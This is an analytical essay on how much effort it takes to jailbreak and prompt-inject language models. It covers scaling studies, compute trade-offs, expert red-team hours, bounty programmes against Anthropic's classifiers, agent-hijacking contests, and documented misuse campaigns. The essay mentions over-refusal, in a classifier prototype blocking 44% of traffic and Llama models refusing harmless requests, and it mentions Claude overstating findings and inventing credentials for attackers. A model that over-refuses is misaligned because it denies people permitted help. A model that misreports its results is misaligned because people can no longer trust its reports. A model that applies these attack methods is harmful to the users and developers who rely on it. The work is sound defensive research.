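The success of an automated attack should depend on the model that runs it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that they would carry out attacks, then ran them against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries on each.

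The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models and fell steeply once the target was the more capable one. The median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where a and t are the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The strongest attacker scored about 62%. For an attacker at that level, the curve gives a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equal, and 5% against a target that scores 85%.

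Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their capability, as measured by exam scores, would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made some of these models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Special training can also make an attacker better than one would expect from its exam score. On ten held-out data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so a general exam would probably not reveal much of that difference.

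The weakest part of the analysis is its forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast treats people as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the exam distinguishes poorly between the newest models. People also apply what they learn on one request to the next, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, but the researchers' four attack methods did not.

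### When the attacking model goes out of date

A tester's attacking model may be close to the best available at the time of the test but well behind a year later. The deployed target stays the same, while outsiders gain access to better attacking models. Kurakin and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of their 100 scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

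| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

A team that tested Gemini 3.7 Flash with an attacker of the same generation would have reported a success rate of about 18%, but the rate rises to 69% when Argon is the attacker.

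The row for Argon as a target is more worrying. The three older attackers found nothing with 150 queries, although in another set of runs Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded about 1% of the time and two open-weight models about 3%. Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries, and in 34% when Kurakin and colleagues raised the limit to 320. A tester with only an older model and 150 queries would not have discovered that Argon was this vulnerable.

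These rates probably overstate the danger to Google's customers. The attacker's goal in each scenario was an unrelated and usually harmless action, chosen to test whether the model obeys planted instructions at all. The tests also ran without Google's filters and other external defences. In a separate test with those defences on, the swarm, running on the open model GLM-5.3, hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. An older public attack succeeded in 2 of 80. The scenarios, attacker and budgets all differ from those in the table, so the defences may not be the only reason for the low figure.

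Testers therefore need to report the attacking model's name and date with any robustness figure, along with the number of attempts. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out. That seems right to me, but a retest helps only if the developer can still strengthen or withdraw the model.

 Developers have a head start, because they can attack with models they haven't released and without the usual refusals.

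Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has trained progressively stronger attackers and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Training the attacker GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, an amount few outside attackers could afford. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an equally strong attacker that used different methods might do better.

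### Does attack or defence gain more from computing power?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much attackers and defenders gain from their computing power. They tested two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the results.

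Larger models were not reliably harder to attack unless they had safety training. Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power used, with or without adversarial training. On the spam task, though, a small amount of adversarial training cut the success rate from about 50% to less than 10% for an attack that used a millionth as much computing power as the model's original training.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much attack computing, A, it takes to keep success at 2% as the defender spends more on adversarial training, D. The relationship is roughly

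A ∝ D^s

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. The exponent also doesn't account for the fact that a developer does adversarial training once, while the attackers in this study had to spend compute again on each example.

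Adversarial training also protected less well against unfamiliar attacks. The larger models kept most of their protection when the researchers moved the attack text slightly, but no model size reliably did when they moved it to a very different position. An attacker who can change the method may therefore need much less effort than the formula describes.

### Risk plotted against computation

Query counts don't measure how much computation each attempt takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead plotted the share of requests broken against the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) used in the attack, including those of the target, the attacking model and the judge. They tested ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters with three attacks: ready-made templates, a language model that rewrites the request, and a gradient-based method.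 Each attack had at most ten steps.

On one model without safety training, template, rewriting and gradient attacks all succeeded on every request within ten steps, so the usual success rate doesn't distinguish them. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 9 trillion operations per request with templates, 11 trillion with rewriting and 59 trillion with gradients.

Moving from the 0.5-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 raised the effort needed to reach 50% success twentyfold for the gradient method but less than threefold for templates. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger version. An attacker will normally choose the easier method, so the twentyfold increase provides very little protection.

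Safety training could also make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. In a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with special safety training, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the gradient method's rose from 36% to 67%. For that version, the computation needed to reach 50% success varied about fivefold between kinds of harm and was lowest for cybercrime.

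Computation is an incomplete measure of effort because it omits the labour of designing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the example of a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet, which would count as needing no computation. The amounts of computation in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study were also small. The gradient method took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request, so a twentyfold difference at that scale would not deter a serious attacker.

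Neither compute study tested a closed frontier model or a model protected by filters, monitoring and account bans, so their exponents and costs don't apply to such systems. Gradient methods need the model's weights, which a hosted service keeps private, but an attacker can develop the attack on an open model and then try it on the hosted one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by developing attacks on a very small Qwen model and trying them on a larger one. The success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with more computation on the small model. On a guarded service, attackers are probably limited less by computing power than by how many queries they can make before the developer notices.

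## How much do expertise, time and large crowds add?

Queries and computing time measure a program's effort fairly well, but they measure human effort poorly, because a specialist may get further in an hour than a beginner does in a month. Studies of human attackers therefore report hours, headcounts or both.

### Expert hours

By December 2025, UK AISI's red team had spent about two years attacking leading developers' safeguards and had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The time needed to break two systems released six months apart differed fortyfold. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, but the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. UK AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer to develop a similar attack.

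Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this team's work, gave further comparisons. The table combines them with the published result.

| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
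| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Breaking a single model can therefore take 10 minutes or five hours, depending on what the attacker wants from it. Open-weight models are also 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to a summary by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that published the talk. UK AISI attributes most of the variation in how hard models are to break to how much developers invest in safeguards. General capability explains little of it. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

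Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, Davies said, so the testers were probably better equipped when they spent seven hours breaking the second system than when they broke the first. The fortyfold difference would therefore underestimate how much the defences improved. However, the first break was so quick because of a publicly known attack, which inflates the difference.

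UK AISI's 2026 results mostly concern cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that UK AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including those in which the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security company Penligent, records universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

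Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology in 2025. Developers have probably extended their stronger defences to cybersecurity since then, although the earlier figure covered a different model and a mixture of harms. A team this skilled has usually been able to find one universal jailbreak in a few days of testing, but not all of them, and it hasn't always had time to check that the developer's repairs worked. UK AISI had only partly broken Fable 5 when the model came out, which may mean that even the first universal jailbreak is taking longer to find.

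### One family of classifiers, attacked repeatedly

Few safeguards have a longer public record of attacks than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test, a two-month bounty programme against a prototype. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

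None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a mean estimate of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But the prototype was too strict for practical use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chat service.

The hours also overstate the pressure on the classifiers, because participants spent some of them exploiting the scoring. Many of the best-scoring reports contained long or loosely related answers that matched items on the grading sheet without giving much usable help. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that released a little more text after the filter had triggered. The result also depends on the choice of questions, because a universal jailbreak has to succeed on even the hardest one. Only four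 reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. A single hard question can therefore make a system appear to withstand thousands of hours of attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and the other two did not meet its criteria.

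The difference between no universal jailbreaks against the prototype and one in the demonstration is too small to show that the demonstration's defences were weaker. If universal jailbreaks occurred at random at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time. The conditions had also changed. Participants in the demonstration faced fewer questions in a narrower domain, and an automatic grader quickly told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters.

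In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four more versions in bounty programmes, each with eight questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Version | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Time to discovery |
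|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

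The production version withstood about 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak while flagging only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a large practical advance on a prototype that refused 44%. But there is little evidence that it is also more robust than the version before it. At the earlier version's rate of five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, a test of 198,000 queries would find one or none about 48% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This comparison favours whichever version had the fewest breaks, because the shortest of thirteen discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one.

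The third version provides the most direct comparison between a crowd and experts, because both groups attacked the same system. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The tools may account for part of the difference.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search found a universal jailbreak for the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The search cost about $330 in queries, but it followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans.

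The classifiers, the guarded models, the questions and the payment rules all changed during this history, so nobody can tell from it how much another thousand hours would add against a fixed defence. Two of the bounties ended without a universal jailbreak, even though people working under other conditions found one. For the prototype, they found it against a different version, and in the other case they found it against the same system.

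### What one expert added to random search

FAR.AI came closer to isolating the effect of expertise by having a program and a person combine the same building blocks into jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 of these blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. In late June and July 2026 the researchers ran all 1,500 against flagship models from four companies.

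All the candidates were static attacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more. They then tried the candidates that passed this second round on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

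| Model | Random candidates | Rate | Expert candidates | Rate | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 6.3% | 385 of 500 | 77% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 231 of 500 | 46% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | – |

The expert's list was half as long as the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. At these rates, random search needs on average 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert needs between one and two for Grok and just over two for Gemini.

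This advantage made little difference to whether an attacker could break a model. Random search with FAR.AI's tools cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker who had the tools didn't need the expert. For the other two models, FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of random search above $14,000, and the expert's choices produced no universal jailbreaks either.

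The true counts for the weaker models are probably higher. When the researchers compared their automated judges with human judges, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the threshold.

Timm and colleagues attributed the expert's advantage to selection. The expert reused a small set of effective building blocks, while the random candidates included many that made no difference or even reduced success. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the expert and random jailbreaks worked best on largely the same combinations of domain and model. When the researchers ranked the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model by average success rate, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. They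 conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed and did not uncover new kinds of vulnerability.

That conclusion fits the data, but the design left the expert little room to find anything new. The expert had to use the same 67 building blocks, spread the candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies, and finalize every attack before seeing how a model responded. The correlation also compares whole domains, so it can't show whether the expert exploited a different weakness within one of them. A single red-teamer chose all 500 candidates, and another might have chosen quite differently.

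UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, while FAR.AI's 500 expert candidates found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks by the time of release, and UK AISI tested long agentic tasks, whereas FAR.AI sent chat messages. UK AISI's experts could also invent methods and adjust them as they went. Timm and colleagues excluded such adaptive attacks because of their cost, and they acknowledge that static attacks tend to stall against the most robust models. Choosing well among known techniques helps most against a model that those techniques can already break, so an expert facing a strong defence probably contributes more by inventing new ones.

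### Why a crowd differs from one expert working longer

An expert who works ten times as long makes more attempts, but with much the same knowledge and habits, while adding people brings in different ideas. The extra hours therefore achieve little if breaking a system takes an idea that the expert would never have.

Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being able to find a working attack, given enough time. If these chances are independent, a group of 339 people has a 97% chance of including someone who can break the system. In this model, a single expert with a 20% chance stays at 20% however long the test lasts. But people who read the same forums try the same things, so a crowd of 339 may contain far fewer than 339 independent searchers. The model also underestimates the expert's chance, because an expert can learn new methods during a long test.

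Anthropic's demonstration had 339 participants, and only one (a team of two) found a fully universal jailbreak. A random selection of ten participants would have had a 3% chance of including the one that succeeded, and an even chance would have required half the crowd. Organisers don't pick testers at random, and a group chosen for its record would do better, but they would have to recognise the right people in advance.

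The crowd also saved calendar time. One person working 40 hours a week would need nearly two years to put in 3,700 hours, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The participants averaged about 11 hours each and finished in a week. But nobody succeeded until the sixth day, so a one-day event with the same people might well have ended without a success.

### Competitions with hundreds of entrants

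Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, has organised two large competitions on AI agents with UK AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the first, in which participants tried to make agents break their own rules, either by talking to them directly or through prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the second, which allowed only prompt injection. In nearly every scenario, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply to the user.

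| | First competition (spring 2025) | Second competition (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Duration | One month | Three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

About 97% of attempts failed in each competition, but participants in the first still broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13 of them. A typical entrant who tried Opus a few dozen times would have concluded that it was safe.

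Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. They also grouped the successful attacks into families of near-identical text that worked across several scenarios. In four of the five families, a single participant had written every attack. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the person who wrote it hadn't entered, the results from the other 463 people might have been noticeably more reassuring. A larger crowd helps mainly because it is more likely to include someone like that.

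The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is compatible with the slowing curves for repeated attempts, because those curves count each request only once, when it first succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues counted every successful attack, including new ones on scenarios that participants had already broken. The 0.5% rate on Opus comes to about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, spread over 13 scenarios. A developer therefore can't tell from the steady growth in successes how quickly the remaining 24 scenarios would be broken.

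It also matters which models the crowd attacks. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A few successful attacks on the strongest model may therefore be more useful to a developer than many easy ones on weak models.

Prizes affect which of these a contest produces. The first competition paid partly for the total number of breaks, which rewarded repeating whatever already worked, and partly for being first to break something. In the human contest in their study of 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so participants could earn money by finding shorter attacks on challenges that others had already solved.

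Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their external filters. But each attack had only one chance to work, and participants could not adjust it as the agent responded.

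Gray Swan now reruns the second competition with new scenarios and newer models. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six runs between the end of 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several developers, for prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them.

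## How do real attackers differ from testers?

Entrants in a red-teaming contest earn money by showing the organisers an attack that works. Criminals and spies have to hide their attacks from the developer and get something useful out of the model before they lose access. Each side has some advantages over the other.

| | Testers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually days or weeks | As long as a suitable model is available |
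| Goal | Often a method that works on most of a list of requests | Sometimes a single usable answer |
| Target | The model under test | Any model they can reach |
| Knowledge of the defence | Sometimes documentation, or a view of which filter triggered | Mostly guesswork and shared tips |
| Accounts | Sometimes exempt from bans | Subject to bans, identity checks and monitoring |
| Skill | Often specialists in breaking models | Anything from beginners to state teams |
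| Checking the output | Grading sheets and expert reviewers | Their own knowledge, or trying it out |
| Successful methods | Reported to the developer, who can block them | Shared with allies or kept secret |

A test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is in practice. For instance, the automated search that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers cost $330, but the testers were exempt from bans. An outsider would also have had to buy replacement accounts. But a test that finds no universal jailbreak may reassure a developer too much, since an attacker may need only one answer.

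### Effort in documented cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 using the coding agent Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic considers the group Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after detecting the group, investigators mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they found them.

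The operators got past Claude's training by lying about who they were and giving it pieces of the attack that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic doesn't say how long they took to work out this method. After that, people did an estimated 10% to 20% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

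The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as login details that didn't work. An intruder can test a password in seconds, but someone following faulty laboratory instructions might not find the mistake for weeks. Unreliable output therefore probably hinders biological misuse more than hacking.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them closely resembles an automated red-team exercise. An AI lab wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as training data for its own model, so it sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked, so its overall failure rate hardly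 mattered.

Other attackers tested the model's work in the real world. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

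One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so the keys' owners paid for the attacks.

Cases like this suggest that an attacker no longer needs much hacking skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues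 say better detection may have contributed.

The correlation probably understates how much skill matters, because the data leave out beginners who achieved nothing and experts who were never caught. The correlation also concerns skill at hacking rather than skill at breaking models, which a hacker doesn't need if they have a copied jailbreak or a good cover story.

### Bans and new accounts

A ban sets an attacker back only by the effort of getting another account, which may be very little for an organised group. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

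The largest operations had thousands of accounts. Anthropic reports that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba harvested Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models, and switched to a second pool of accounts when it banned nearly 5,000 in the first. At its peak the campaign made almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate it could have matched the 198,000 queries of the bounty on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production classifiers in under two hours. (It was collecting training data and not looking for dangerous advice, so the comparison only shows how many queries such a network can make.)

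Spreading traffic across more accounts makes each one less conspicuous. According to Anthropic, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about 56 requests, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

Most attackers don't have a network like this, but they can buy access from someone who does. Resellers sell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and stolen keys, and a stolen key also makes the attacker's activity appear to come from the key's owner. An attacker suspected of links to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole one company's key and used it against other targets for about three weeks.

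Account controls still stop some people. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed the 2025 espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues describe a programme in which Anthropic vets defenders before letting them use its models for higher-risk cyber tasks that could serve either attack or defence.

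### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied misuse from the attackers' side through 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. In the findings, summarised in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members said both of the group's main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for help with weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks.

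The factions had specialist units for using language models. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions up to commanders or the unit, which queried the models and sent answers back. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and around 30 to 50 people attended one session. When a model refused a request, members could ask the trainers for help. When a company blocked an account or it became risky to use, they switched to another.

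This changes how to count effort. A novice working alone might need weeks to get past a refusal, but a fighter in this system only has to pass on a question. The group only has to do the training once and can use the method for every later request, even if the member who first learned it leaves.

Less organised extremists share the work too. The German broadcaster DW cites an analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who saw supporters of extremist groups exchange prompts and links to conversations, discuss how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

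Groups such as Boko Haram may find it harder to check a model's answers. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But someone who uses a model to avoid dangerous experiments has no safe way to find out whether it is wrong.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) relies on the memories of people who have left Boko Haram. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The interviews date from summer 2025 and early 2026, so they can't show whether the same methods would work on the latest safeguards. Juelich also cites a newer test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had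 all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

Disclosed cases are a heavily biased sample of misuse. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues selected accounts whose malicious activity the company could describe in enough detail to classify. This tends to exclude people who left after a brief attempt.

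Detection adds another bias, because attackers who send more messages are more likely to be found. Suppose each harmful message has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an investigation. An attacker who sends 100 messages has a 1% chance of being found, and one who sends 30,000 has a 95% chance. If there were 100 small attackers for every large one, investigators would find about equal numbers of each. A reader of their report could conclude that half of all attackers run large operations, when only about 1% do.

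The reports also leave out most of what people do with other models, because Anthropic generally doesn't see how they use another company's model or an open-weight model on their own computers. Even on Claude, some of the virologists' platform traffic went through a service that keeps no record of the content.

An absence of cases is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and attributes this partly to their stronger safeguards. But attackers may also have found cheaper models good enough, or gone undetected. Anthropic has an interest in crediting its safeguards, though its report does support that explanation with the case of an attacker who tried Fable and gave up.

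A systematic search of a defined group is more informative than a collection of striking cases. Anthropic did one, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These reports show that some attackers keep going for weeks, replace thousands of accounts and test thousands of techniques. But none of them gives the number of hours between an attacker's first attempt and first working jailbreak, so a developer can't use them to work out whether a system that took red-teamers seven hours to break would take a typical criminal a day or a year.

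### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker who meets a refusal can try another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that, of four models, the most expensive to break cost more than 100 times as much as the least expensive. It argues that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier model an attacker can reach.

Anthropic's September report shows attackers switching to models with weaker safeguards. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to harvest Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The virologists' platform automated the switch by routing biology questions to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test to check that questions Claude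 would normally reject never reached it.

Attackers who switch to a model with weaker safeguards get less help if that model is also less capable. One researcher, who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

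So an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break among those that can do the job. Better safeguards on the newest model would make no difference for an old, simple task that almost any model could do. They matter for tasks that only the newest model can do, and there are fewer of these as other models catch up. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated from external data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. At that pace, safeguards on a closed model delay access to a new capability by less than a year.

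### Does a jailbreak spoil the answer?

Some defenders have hoped that jailbreaking a model will make its answers worse. A complicated jailbreak gives the model extra work, such as decoding a disguised question, and this may reduce the quality of its answers. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. If the loss were large, safeguards would offer some protection even after they failed, because an attacker who couldn't check the answers would be relying on bad advice.

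Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this hope on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and applied each one to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a careful attacker would try to do.

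Jailbreaks lowered the scores of stronger models much less than those of weaker ones. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at this setting beat Sonnet 4.5's normal score on every set of questions. One reason for the smaller loss is that stronger models can decode disguised text that weaker ones can't.

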